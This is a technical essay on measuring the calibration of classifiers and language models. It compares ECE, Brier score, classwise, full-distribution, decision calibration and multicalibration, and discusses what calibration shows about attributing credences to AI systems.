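A system can also achieve a low ECE without distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers 30% of questions correctly and always reports 30% confidence. Its ECE is close to 0. The problem shows up in another common measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This model's AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing.

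This differs from Dawid's forecaster who always says 0.3, because the model's answers can vary from case to case and be very good. *JUCAL* (2026) describes how to produce the effect in an existing classifier. The method keeps the classifier's answers, replaces the probability of each chosen answer with the classifier's overall accuracy, and gives smaller probabilities to the other answers. The accuracy stays the same and the ECE falls to 0, but the confidence no longer gives any information about the individual case.

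A person who knew only that she was right 90% of the time could have a credence of 0.9 in each of her answers. But an engineer could print "90%" under every answer of a program that has no information about its own reliability. The number would then come from the engineer's test results, and we would have no reason to attribute it to the program as a credence. A constant 0.9 also cannot support comparative claims, such as that a system is surer that one flower is a setosa than that another is a virginica.

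Something similar can happen to a smaller degree without anyone intending it. *RCProb* (2026) compares methods for turning large collections of decision trees into simpler models that people can read. One method, DFT, had the lowest ECE but did much worse than the others on the Brier and logarithmic scores. Its average confidence (72.3%) was close to its accuracy (71.7%). The paper's proposed method was more overconfident, with an average confidence of 91.0%, but it was also far more accurate, at 86.1%. The differences in ECE were also too uncertain to show that any of the five methods was better calibrated than another, which is a further reason not to choose among them by ECE.

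### Temperature scaling

Engineers can also lower a model's ECE after training, and the most popular method is temperature scaling. They take a fresh set of cases with known answers, find the temperature T that gives the best average logarithmic score on those cases, and use that value from then on in the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities. The network itself doesn't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician D. R. Cox proposed in 1958.

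Temperature scaling can greatly reduce ECE. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 classes, and estimated its ECE at 16.53% before temperature scaling and 1.26% afterwards. The network's answers, and therefore its accuracy, stayed the same. For the iris with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, a temperature of 2 gives about 0.52, 0.20 and 0.28. Setosa is still first, virginica second and versicolor third, and no positive temperature can change that order.

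A low ECE is probably not enough to show that a network has credences. The engineers lowered this network's ECE from 16.53% by dividing its scores by a constant, and it is more plausible that any credences it has were already there than that the division created them. The improvement is still some evidence about the network. Guo and colleagues remark that accuracy matched confidence at every level after they adjusted only one parameter. A single parameter can correct general overconfidence, but it could hardly produce a match at every level unless the raw scores already distinguished easier cases from harder ones. That information is part of what we would expect to find if the network had degrees of confidence.

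With three or more answers, temperature can also change which of two cases a program seems more confident about. Suppose a program assigns three species probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for one flower, and 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01 for another. It seems slightly more confident about the first flower. At a temperature of 2, the highest probabilities are about 0.46 for the first flower and 0.51 for the second, so it seems more confident about the second, although the species are still ranked in the same order for each flower. Anyone who wants to say which flower the program is surer about therefore has to defend a choice of temperature, even if they do not care about the exact numbers.

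Temperature scaling also does little for top-label calibration. If a program's scores are alike when it names disease 1 and when it names disease 2, a single temperature cannot make it less confident in the first case and more confident in the second. When Gupta and Ramdas applied temperature scaling to ResNet-50, the top-label calibration error fell only from 0.025 to 0.022 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.118 to 0.114 on CIFAR-100. For some other networks it did not change at all. These networks had been trained with the Brier score as the loss, so they may have had little general overconfidence left for a temperature to correct.

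More flexible adjustments also have drawbacks. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes the chosen answer, so a linear method that treated the diseases differently would change some of the diagnoses. Gupta and Ramdas avoid this by keeping the answers and correcting the confidence separately for each one. In their example, this would replace the 0.6 with 0.2 for disease 1 and 1.0 for disease 2. But the method needs enough cases for every answer. It reduced ResNet-50's top-label error on CIFAR-10 to 0.020 but raised it on CIFAR-100 to 0.143, probably because the network chose some of the 100 classes very rarely.

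### Calibration and honest reporting

Teddy Seidenfeld raised a more general objection in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). Judging forecasters by their calibration over a limited number of forecasts gives them a reason to announce something other than what they believe. A forecaster with detailed evidence about each day may get a better calibration score by ignoring that evidence and announcing the frequency of rain over a larger class of days, because that frequency is easier to predict.

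*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives a modern version of the problem. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability of a yes/no event for each of many people, and these probabilities are all different and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If she reports them honestly, each number occurs only once, so the observed frequency for that number is 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from what she reported. For 100 people, her expected error is about 0.48. If she instead reports 0.5 for everyone, it is about 0.04.

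Grouping similar forecasts reduces the penalty for honesty but does not remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that if a forecaster replaces all her forecasts with their average, her error never goes up, whatever the outcomes. This holds for ECE, its grouped versions and the other calibration measures known before their paper. For ECE, the reason is the same as in the example of the two diseases. Once every forecast is the same, all the cases fall into one group, and forecasts that were too high cancel forecasts that were too low. In an unlimited population, the honest forecaster would have an error of 0, so she would not be penalized, but she would still do no better than with the constant forecast.

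Developers may want their classifier to look well calibrated. If they choose between two versions by ECE alone, they may choose the one whose confidence is less informative about individual cases. The usual remedy is to report a proper scoring rule beside the ECE. In the example of the two diseases, a program that gives every diagnosis 0.6 and one that gives 0.2 to disease 1 and 1.0 to disease 2 both have an ECE of 0. If we apply the Brier score to whether each diagnosis is right, the first program scores 0.24 and the second a better 0.08. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in language models, reports the Brier score and AUROC together with ECE for this reason.

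Seidenfeld's objection applies to the familiar calibration measures, but not to every possible one. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) began a systematic search for measures that reward honesty, and Hartline and colleagues found one that does so perfectly. It divides the forecasts into two groups at a random threshold, adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes in each group, and squares the two totals. The score averages the result over all thresholds and adjusts it for the number of cases. A forecaster minimises her expected score by reporting her actual probabilities. Like any calibration measure, it still needs to be used alongside something like the Brier score, because in large samples it does not distinguish a forecaster who always repeats the long-run frequency from a calibrated one who knows more.

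The Brier score also needs care, because it depends on accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that if a model always reports confidence q and is right a fraction a of the time, its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). Suppose two models always report 0.9, and the first is right 60% of the time and the second 80%. The first then scores 0.33 and the second 0.17, which is much better, although the second model's confidence is no more useful for telling which of its answers are right.

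A language model that is free to give any answer could get a perfect score of 0 on both the Brier score and ECE by answering every question with an obvious falsehood and stating a confidence of 0%. Reporting its accuracy as well would expose this. So would applying the scoring rule to the probabilities of all the possible answers, since the model would then have to give the correct answer a high probability to do well.

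## Calibration of every answer and of the whole distribution

For the iris with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, confidence calibration and top-label calibration place no condition on the 0.1 for versicolor or the 0.2 for virginica. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why such numbers can matter with two hypothetical classifiers that process the same image of a road. Both give 0.9 to "no creature", but one gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other gives it to "animal". A check of only the chosen answer can't distinguish these outputs, although a self-driving car might need to respond to them differently.

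One way to test the other numbers is to take the answers one at a time. We collect every flower for which the program gave versicolor 0.1, whichever species it chose, and see whether 10% of them are versicolor. Then we do the same for every other species and every other number. If p_k(X) is the probability that the program gives to answer k in case X, the program is classwise calibrated if, for every k,

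P(Y = k | p_k(X)) = p_k(X).

Full-distribution calibration is stricter, because it compares only flowers that have all three numbers in common. Among the flowers with exactly 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, 70% should be setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica. With p(X) for the whole vector, the condition is

P(Y = k | p(X)) = p_k(X) for every k.

*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) calls this "strong calibration", and other papers call it canonical or distribution calibration.

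### Which notions imply which

A program with full-distribution calibration also has classwise, top-label and confidence calibration. The flowers for which it gives setosa 0.7 may have different vectors, such as (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3, 0), but 70% of the flowers with each vector are setosa, so 70% of the whole group are. The same averaging works if we group the flowers by chosen answer and confidence, or by confidence alone.

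Classwise calibration does not imply confidence calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues show this with 40 cases in four groups of ten.

| Probabilities given | Times each answer was right, out of ten |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

The program gives answer 1 a probability of 0.4 in 20 cases, and answer 1 is right in 3 + 5 = 8 of them, or 40%. It gives answer 1 a probability of 0.3 in the other 20 cases, and answer 1 is right in 6 of them, or 30%. The numbers for answers 2 and 3 also match, so the program is classwise calibrated. But its confidence is 0.4 only for the vectors (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and in those 20 cases the chosen answer is right 4 + 3 = 7 times, or 35%. The classwise check does not detect this because it also counts the cases with (0.4, 0.6, 0.0), where answer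 1 was right more than 40% of the time but was not the chosen answer.

Top-label calibration also doesn't imply classwise calibration. The forecaster who always gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 is top-label calibrated, because answer 1 is correct 40% of the time. But the forecaster isn't classwise calibrated, because answer 2 always gets 0.3 and is correct half the time.

The classwise error can be smaller than the error for confidence calibration. In the 40 cases above, the classwise error is 0 and the ECE is 0.025. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to evaluating medical image analysis, wrongly states that the classwise error is always at least as large. When there are only two possible answers, classwise and full-distribution calibration are equivalent, but confidence calibration is not equivalent to them. *Metrics Reloaded* and Vaicenavicius and colleagues both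 state that all the notions they define are equivalent in this case. Suppose the two diseases in Gupta and Ramdas's example are the only possibilities. The program that gives every diagnosis a probability of 0.6 is still confidence calibrated, although only 20% of the patients for whom it gives disease 1 that probability have the disease.

### Six vectors that pass every test but one

Vaicenavicius and colleagues devised an example, reprinted by Maier-Hein and colleagues, that separates full-distribution calibration from all the other notions at once. A program with three possible answers gives six different probability vectors, each in one sixth of all cases. Each row below shows one vector, with each answer's actual frequency after its given probability. The first row is the vector (0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

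| Answer 1: given / actual | Answer 2: given / actual | Answer 3: given / actual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.1 |

The program's confidence is always 0.6. The rows of the table, from top to bottom, show that its chosen answer is right with frequency 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. These frequencies average 0.6, so the program is confidence calibrated.

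The program is classwise calibrated. It gives answer 1 a probability of 0.1 in two rows, where the answer's frequencies are 0.2 and 0.0, which average 0.1. In the two rows where it gives answer 1 0.3, the frequencies are 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3. In the two rows where it gives 0.6, they are 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6. The averages also match for answer 2, and for answer 3 the probability equals the frequency in every row. Top-label calibration follows because the program chooses an answer exactly when it gives that answer 0.6. Its second and third choices, which it gives 0.3 and 0.1, are right 30% and 10% of the time.

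But none of the six vectors matches its frequencies. In every row, the program's probability for answer 1 is off by 0.1, and its probability for answer 2 is off by 0.1 in the opposite direction.

An error of 0.1 can lead to a larger error in a conditional credence. Suppose the answers are three diseases and the program gives a patient (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). A further test then rules out disease 3 and reveals nothing else. A doctor who relies on the program will have a credence of 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75 that the patient has disease 2. But if 0.2 of the patients with this vector have disease 1 and 0.2 have disease 2, then only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5 of those without disease 3 have disease 2.

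Someone who trusts the 0.75 will accept bets that lose money. Suppose a bet wins $2 if the patient has disease 2, loses $5 if the patient has disease 1, and is cancelled if the patient has disease 3. For 100 patients with this vector, the program's numbers imply 30 wins and 10 losses, for a profit of $10. The actual result is 20 wins and 20 losses, for a loss of $60.

She might not discover this from her total winnings. Suppose someone offers her the same bet on 100 patients with each of the six vectors. According to the program's numbers, she should take it only for (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). She expects to make $10 on the first group and $70 on the second, for a total of $80. She actually loses $60 on the first and makes $140 on the second, which also totals $80. She has to keep separate accounts for each vector to see that she should have refused the bet for (0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

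### "Cat or dog"

With more than three possible answers, a classwise calibrated program can be miscalibrated on something even simpler than a conditional credence, namely the credence that the answer is one of two. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) point out in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that a program's numbers for "cat" and "dog" can each be calibrated while their sum is far from the frequency of "cat or dog". Four equally common groups of pictures are enough to show this.

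| Group | "Cat": given / actual | "Dog": given / actual | "Cat or dog": given / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.4 |

The program gives "cat" 0.3 for exactly the pictures in groups A and B, and 30% of those pictures show cats. Its other numbers for "cat" and "dog" also match the frequencies. The rest of the probability can go to "car" and "boat", with numbers that are also classwise calibrated. But "cat or dog" is true of 80% of the pictures for which the program's numbers for "cat" and "dog" add up to 0.6, and of only 20% of those for which they add up to 0.4. With only three answers, classwise calibration rules this out, because "answer 1 or answer 2" is the same as "not answer 3".

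Classwise calibration therefore supports claims about a system's credence in one listed answer at a time, but not claims about combinations of those answers or about what the system's credences imply once someone has ruled an answer out.

### Deferring to a whole set of credences

Attributing a whole credal state to a system means attributing all its credences together, along with the conditional credences that follow from them. The main argument for judging such a state by full-distribution calibration is that if we defer to an expert by adopting their credences as our own, we should take all of those credences into account. The frequencies that matter are therefore those among cases where the expert has the same full set of credences.

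Philosophers distinguish two rules of deference that closely resemble classwise and full-distribution calibration. Gallow defines both in *Local and Global Deference*. Under the local rule, your credence in a proposition, given that the expert's probability for it is n, should be n. Under the global rule, your credence in the proposition, given the expert's entire set of probabilities, should be the expert's probability for it. A doctor who sees the program's whole vector and adopts it follows the global rule. Her credences will match the frequencies for every vector only if the program has full-distribution calibration.

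Gallow's own conclusion seems to count against this argument. He proves that the two rules differ only in cases like one Gaifman described in 1988, and suggests that Bayesian epistemologists need not worry about the difference. But the program with six vectors looks like an ordinary case, and classwise and full-distribution calibration differ in it.

This is because Gallow's local rule applies to every proposition, not just to the three answers. One such proposition is "the patient has disease 2 and the program gave (0.1, 0.3, 0.6)". If we treat the program as an expert that is certain of its own output, its credence in this conjunction is 0.3 when it outputs that vector and 0 otherwise. Anyone who follows the local rule for the conjunction must therefore have a credence of 0.3 in disease 2 given the whole vector, which is what the global rule requires. In general, according to *No One Can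 Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, the two rules are equivalent if the expert is certain of their own credences and has all your evidence and more.

Classwise calibration is weaker than local deference because it tests only the listed answers, while local deference covers every proposition. Gallow's result supports the argument for full-distribution calibration because deferring to the program about every proposition, even one at a time, already requires its whole probability vectors to be calibrated.

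The argument shows what would make a whole credal state worth deferring to, but not what it takes to have one. We know of no human with full-distribution calibration. People rarely give probabilities for a complete list of answers, and they almost never give the same set of probabilities often enough for anyone to compare it with how often each answer is correct. If having credences required full-distribution calibration, we would have no good reason to attribute credences to each other.

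The argument also proves too much if we take "all of the expert's credences" literally. A meteorologist who gives rain 0.7 today also has credences about the traffic, her children and the next election, and she will probably never have exactly the same combination again. That leaves a single case, in which the observed frequency of rain is either 0 or 1. So we have to decide which of her credences to take into account. Her credences in the answers to a single question are a convenient choice, and they include the ones most likely to bear on bets on that question, but the idea of deference does not itself single them out.

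Full-distribution calibration does not require much knowledge either. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a classifier has it if it groups cases by any feature and gives each case the true frequencies of the answers in its group. Giving the overall frequencies for every case is therefore enough here too. Maier-Hein and colleagues accordingly warn against reading a calibrated number as an individual patient's risk.

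### How many cases a test needs

Testing full-distribution calibration directly requires enough cases with the same probability vector to compare each probability in it with how often that answer is correct. The number of possible vectors grows quickly with the number of answers. If probabilities come in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible vectors for three answers and 92,378 for ten. The CIFAR-10 image dataset, which has ten classes, contains only 10,000 test images.

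Gopalan and colleagues prove that no cleverer test can avoid the problem in general. Suppose we want a test that accepts a perfectly calibrated program at least two thirds of the time, and that rejects a program at least two thirds of the time if its vectors are, on average, at least a distance α from those of any perfectly calibrated one. For k possible answers, once k is large enough, the test needs at least

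(c/α)^((k − 1)/2)

cases, where c is a fixed constant. For a small α, every two extra answers multiply this number by c/α.

The proof compares two kinds of program that use the same set of vectors. For the first kind, a new answer is drawn each time a vector appears, with the probabilities that the vector gives, so the program is perfectly calibrated. For the second kind, an answer is drawn this way only the first time a vector appears, and every later case with that vector has the same answer, so the program is badly calibrated. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart until some vector has appeared twice. The number of vectors is exponential in k, and, as with shared birthdays, the first repeat tends to come after a number of cases roughly equal to the square root of the number of vectors.

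This result is about the worst case. A program that uses only six vectors is easy to test, however many answers there are. Full-distribution calibration is also much easier to refute than to confirm, because a program that clearly fails a classwise or confidence test cannot have it.

Maier-Hein and colleagues also recommend reporting the square root of the Brier score, which is an upper limit on the full-distribution error and doesn't require grouping cases. This limit can be very loose. For the program with six vectors, the average Brier score, adding the squared distances for all three answers, is 0.54, so the limit is about 0.73. The actual error, measured in the same way, is about 0.14. The Brier score is high mainly because the cases are hard to predict.

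Full-distribution calibration may be a sensible ideal for a classifier with a thousand answers or a language model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens, but researchers will rarely be able to offer it as evidence. Claims about credences that rest on calibration data will usually have to be narrower.

### Weighted calibration

Gopalan and colleagues use a general definition, weighted calibration, that covers a whole range of narrower tests. We can think of it as a market. For each case, the program sets a price for a ticket on each answer equal to the probability it gives, and the ticket pays $1 if that answer is right. A trader sees some or all of the prices and decides how many tickets to buy or sell, up to one for each answer. If v is the vector of prices, w(v) lists the numbers of tickets the trader buys (negative if she sells), and y has a 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the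 others, her average profit is

E[ Σ_k w_k(v) × (y_k − v_k) ].

The weighted calibration error is the largest average profit or loss that any trading rule in a chosen family can make. If the family contains every possible rule, an error of 0 is equivalent to full-distribution calibration. For classwise calibration, each trader deals in one answer and sees only its price. For confidence calibration, the trader deals only in the program's chosen answer and sees its price but not which answer it is. For top-label calibration, she also sees which answer it is.

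None of these restricted traders can make a profit against the program with six vectors, but a trader who sees all three prices can. When the vector is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), she can buy a ticket on answer 1 for $0.10 and sell one on answer 2 for $0.30. Each of those two answers is then right 20% of the time, so she makes an average of $0.10 on each ticket. She can make the same profit on the other five vectors by buying the underpriced ticket and selling the overpriced one.

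What a weighted test shows about a program's credences depends on the trading rules it includes. If traders can buy "cat" and "dog" together and see the total price, a program that passes has a calibrated number for "cat or dog". Someone who says that the program has well-calibrated credences about animals would want such rules in the test. Lane describes a similar method, called "calibration lenses", in which a researcher merges some answers, or asks only whether the right answer is among the program's five most likely ones, and tests calibration for the simpler question. Usefully, the researcher has to list the propositions or bets in question before claiming that the program's credences are calibrated.

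### Decision calibration

In practice, people consult a program because they have something to decide. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore start from a list of decisions. A hospital might have to decide whether to treat a skin lesion, with a different loss for each combination of treatment and disease. For each patient, the hospital chooses whichever option has the lowest expected loss according to the program's numbers. Decision calibration requires that the average loss those numbers predict equals the average loss that the hospital actually suffers:

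E[loss if the answer were drawn from p(X)] = E[loss with the true answer].

This must hold for every loss function on the list, including when the hospital follows the rule that would be best for a different listed loss function. Anyone whose loss function is on the list then knows her average loss in advance, and she could not lower it by using the rule for another listed loss function.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the older notions are decision calibration for particular lists of decisions. Confidence calibration covers the choice between naming an answer and saying "I don't know" for a fixed penalty, like the choice faced by the diagnostic program that could pass a case to a person. Classwise calibration covers decisions about a single answer, such as whether to act as if the patient has disease 1, act as if she does not, or pass. Full-distribution calibration covers every possible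 decision.

The program with six vectors fails even when there are only two options, such as taking or declining a bet. One such bet wins $7 if the patient has disease 3, loses $3 if it is disease 2 and loses $23 if it is disease 1. The program predicts an average profit only for patients it assigns (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and that profit is $1. The bettor actually loses an average of $1 on these patients, and this time she has no gains on other patients to offset the loss.

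Most people choose among a modest number of options, and Zhao and colleagues show that testing then takes far fewer cases. When the list contains every loss function with a given number of options, the number of cases needed to test for decision calibration grows only as a polynomial in the number of options and the number of answers. The test only has to check whether the program's numbers are right on average among all the cases in which they recommend the same option. If a program passes, we could take any one of these loss functions and replace all the vectors that recommend the same option with their average. The new program would have full-distribution calibration and would recommend the same options as before.

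Zhao and colleagues also give a method for correcting a program. It groups the vectors by the option they recommend, searching for the grouping in which the numbers are furthest from the frequencies. It then shifts the numbers in each group by their average error and repeats the search. They tested it on HAM10000, a collection of images of skin lesions in seven categories, with a network that was about 90% accurate. When a hospital had to choose between treating and not treating, its actual loss was generally much greater than the loss calculated from the network's numbers. Temperature scaling, which they applied first in all their experiments, had not closed this gap. After the correction, the two losses almost matched. With 500 randomly generated loss functions and three options, the method reduced both the average gap and the worst gap. It also helped, though less, on ImageNet, a larger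 collection of images with 1,000 classes.

Decision calibration has a counterpart in the philosophy of deference. *Deference done better* proposes that deferring to someone involves preferring to use their opinions instead of your own for any decision. By this standard, nobody should defer completely to the program with six vectors. Someone who defers to it accepts the $7 bet for one patient in six and loses money, while a person who knows only that the diseases are equally common would decline the bet and lose nothing. Deference can also be limited. The post *local trust* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is an expert on tomorrow's weather but not on your schedule. Decision calibration for a short list of decisions is a reason for this kind of limited deference.

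Decision calibration supports the claim that, for these decisions and this population, a person can use the system's numbers as if they were well-calibrated credences. This is a claim about how good the numbers are as advice. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the hospital has options and losses, and the program need not prefer any outcome to any other. Decision calibration therefore does not show that the numbers guide the program's own behaviour. Mentalists and behaviourists would both want to know whether they do before calling them the program's credences. The guarantees also hold only on average, so the hospital cannot promise an individual patient that her expected loss is low.

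### Choosing among the notions

Decision calibration needs fewer cases than full-distribution calibration, but it may need an impractical amount of computation. Gopalan and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can check and correct decision calibration in time polynomial in the number of answers, even for decisions with two options. The difficulty comes from sharp thresholds, where a tiny change in the program's numbers can change the recommended option.

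Their alternative, projected smooth calibration, replaces these thresholds with rules that change gradually as the numbers change. For any fixed tolerance α, an algorithm can test whether a program meets it in polynomial time, although the degree of the polynomial grows as α shrinks. A program that passes has nearly calibrated numbers for every set of answers, so its total for "animal" is close to a calibrated probability that the picture shows an animal.

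Recent work has not settled which notion to use. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) favours full-distribution calibration because calibrating all the answers may be crucial when a decision or another program uses the whole vector, especially if some answers carry more risk than others. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) repeats the view of *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) that full-distribution calibration is notoriously hard to estimate and may be stricter than practice requires. Both of these papers describe classwise calibration as a common, milder notion, though the work of testing it still grows in proportion to the number of classes. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend estimating the full-distribution error and an error for each class by default, and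 using ECE only in rare cases.

These recommendations are mostly about how people will use a classifier's output, and for that purpose a list of decisions is probably the best guide. Projected smooth calibration is not enough for someone who wants to attribute a single credal state to the system. It guarantees that the program's number for "animal" is close to a calibrated number, and likewise for "vehicle" and "has four legs". But Gopalan and colleagues point out that the calibrated numbers for different sets of answers may be inconsistent with one another, so there may be no single calibrated distribution close to the program's own. Testing whether there is one again takes a number of cases exponential in the number of answers.

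## Calibration depends on which cases are pooled

A credence is about one case, such as whether this patient has disease 1 or whether this answer is right. Calibration concerns many cases, so the result of any calibration test, even one for full-distribution calibration, can depend on which cases the tester pools.

Suppose a language model answers equal numbers of yes/no questions on geography and medicine, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is right 90% of the time on geography and 50% on medicine. Overall it is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0. If it is equally accurate when it says yes and when it says no, it also has full-distribution calibration. But its confidence is 0.2 below its accuracy on geography and 0.2 above its accuracy on medicine.

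The 50% for medicine also comes from pooling cases, though fewer of them. Within medicine, the model might be right 80% of the time on anatomy and 20% on drug doses. *The calibration question* (1984) concludes that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any single event, and treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. That seems too strong as advice, since someone acting on one of the model's medical answers would do better to rely on the 50% than the 70%. But the paper is right that no pool is automatically the correct one for a given case.

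### Changing the mix of questions

The model's ECE of 0 also depends on each subject having the same number of questions. The table compares this model with a second one that has the same accuracy in each subject but assigns confidence 0.9 to its geography answers and 0.5 to its medicine answers.

| Share of geography questions | Accuracy | ECE of the model that always says 0.7 | ECE of the model that says 0.9 or 0.5 |
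|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 75% | 80% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 50% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0% | 50% | 0.2 | 0 |

A tester could make the first model look perfectly calibrated, underconfident or overconfident just by changing the mix of subjects. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats calibration as a property of a confidence score together with a distribution of questions. Changing the mix of these two subjects would not affect the second model's calibration, but changing the questions within a subject could, for example by including more about drug doses.

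Real question sets differ by much more than this. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) report in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 83% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and 21% on PopQA, a set of short-answer questions. An average confidence of 0.8 would be about right on MMLU and far too high on PopQA. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that many models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

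Calibration also depends on how many correct answers each question has. If a model names a Beatle at random when asked for one, each name has an answer frequency of about 0.25, but every answer is right. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested 15 ways of measuring or improving confidence on 12,000 factual questions, using models from four families. As the number of correct answers per question rose, accuracy went up and confidence went down. The methods were therefore badly miscalibrated when questions with different numbers of correct answers were pooled, although researchers had mostly studied them on questions with a single correct answer.

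### Multicalibration

One remedy is to test each subject separately. But people can also divide questions by difficulty, length or number of correct answers, and these groups overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group on a list at the same time. If h(X) is the probability of "yes", or the confidence that an answer is right, then for every group S on the list and every value q,

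P(Y = 1 | h(X) = q, X in S) = q.

The working definition allows an error of up to α and lets the tester set aside up to a fraction α of each group. The model that always outputs 0.7 is calibrated on the whole set of questions, but it fails if the groups tested include geography or medicine.

Concern about discrimination motivated multicalibration. Suppose a lender gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. The lender's predictions are calibrated for the community, but its creditworthy members cannot get loans. Multicalibration protects them if the lender could have identified them from its data.

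That condition matters because anyone can find a group with bad predictions once the results are known. For the rain forecaster, one such group is the days on which she said 0.7 and it stayed dry. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who finds a set of people who did better than predicted and has to decide whether the program failed to use relevant information or the people were lucky. They count only groups that a reasonably simple calculation could have identified beforehand. They also require the groups to be fairly large, because calibration for every individual would amount to perfect prediction.

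To achieve multicalibration, their algorithm looks for a group and a value of h where the predictions differ from the observed frequency, shifts those predictions towards that frequency, and repeats the search. In the example, it would change 0.7 to 0.9 for geography and to 0.5 for medicine, which would improve the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. The number of labelled cases it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million roughly doubles it. Computing time can be a bigger obstacle, since it generally grows in proportion to the number of groups.

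Fedorova and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3-8B. They showed the model each question with the answer it had given, asked whether the answer was correct, and divided the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". They then corrected these scores for 39 topics in MMLU. Among answers about computer security with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. These figures suggest good calibration, but they combine two groups with very different accuracy. The model had written out its reasoning before answering, and its accuracy was 50.0% when that reasoning considered several plausible answers and 90.6% when it didn't. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

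Judging by the percentages, the first group has only 34 answers and the second 53, and Fedorova and colleagues chose the case as an illustration. Their wider results are more persuasive. They grouped answers by features of the reasoning as well as by topic, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and tested the corrected scores on new questions. Correcting for both kinds of group instead of topics alone improved the Brier score from 0.127 to 0.112 on MMLU, and by between 4.5% and 15.0% across four question sets. Correcting for the reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, compared with a single correction for all answers.

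Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for groups specified in advance. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) avoids the need to specify groups by estimating how over- or underconfident a model is across the whole range of inputs.

### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures how much variation in accuracy a calibration test averages away. Let C be the accuracy among all cases with the same confidence h, and let Q be the accuracy among all cases with the same input. For yes/no outcomes, the expected Brier score is then a sum of three parts:

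Brier score = E[(h − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first part is the calibration loss, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is the loss that would remain even for the best possible predictor with these inputs. Together, the second and third make up the refinement loss of the Brier score.

If the subject is the only input that matters, the model that always says 0.7 has a calibration part of 0, a grouping loss of 0.2² = 0.04 and a remaining loss of 0.17. But a language model's input is the whole question. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, and the question has a settled answer, Q is either 0 or 1, so the remaining loss is 0 and the grouping loss is the full 0.21. How much of the model's error counts as avoidable depends on how finely we describe the cases.

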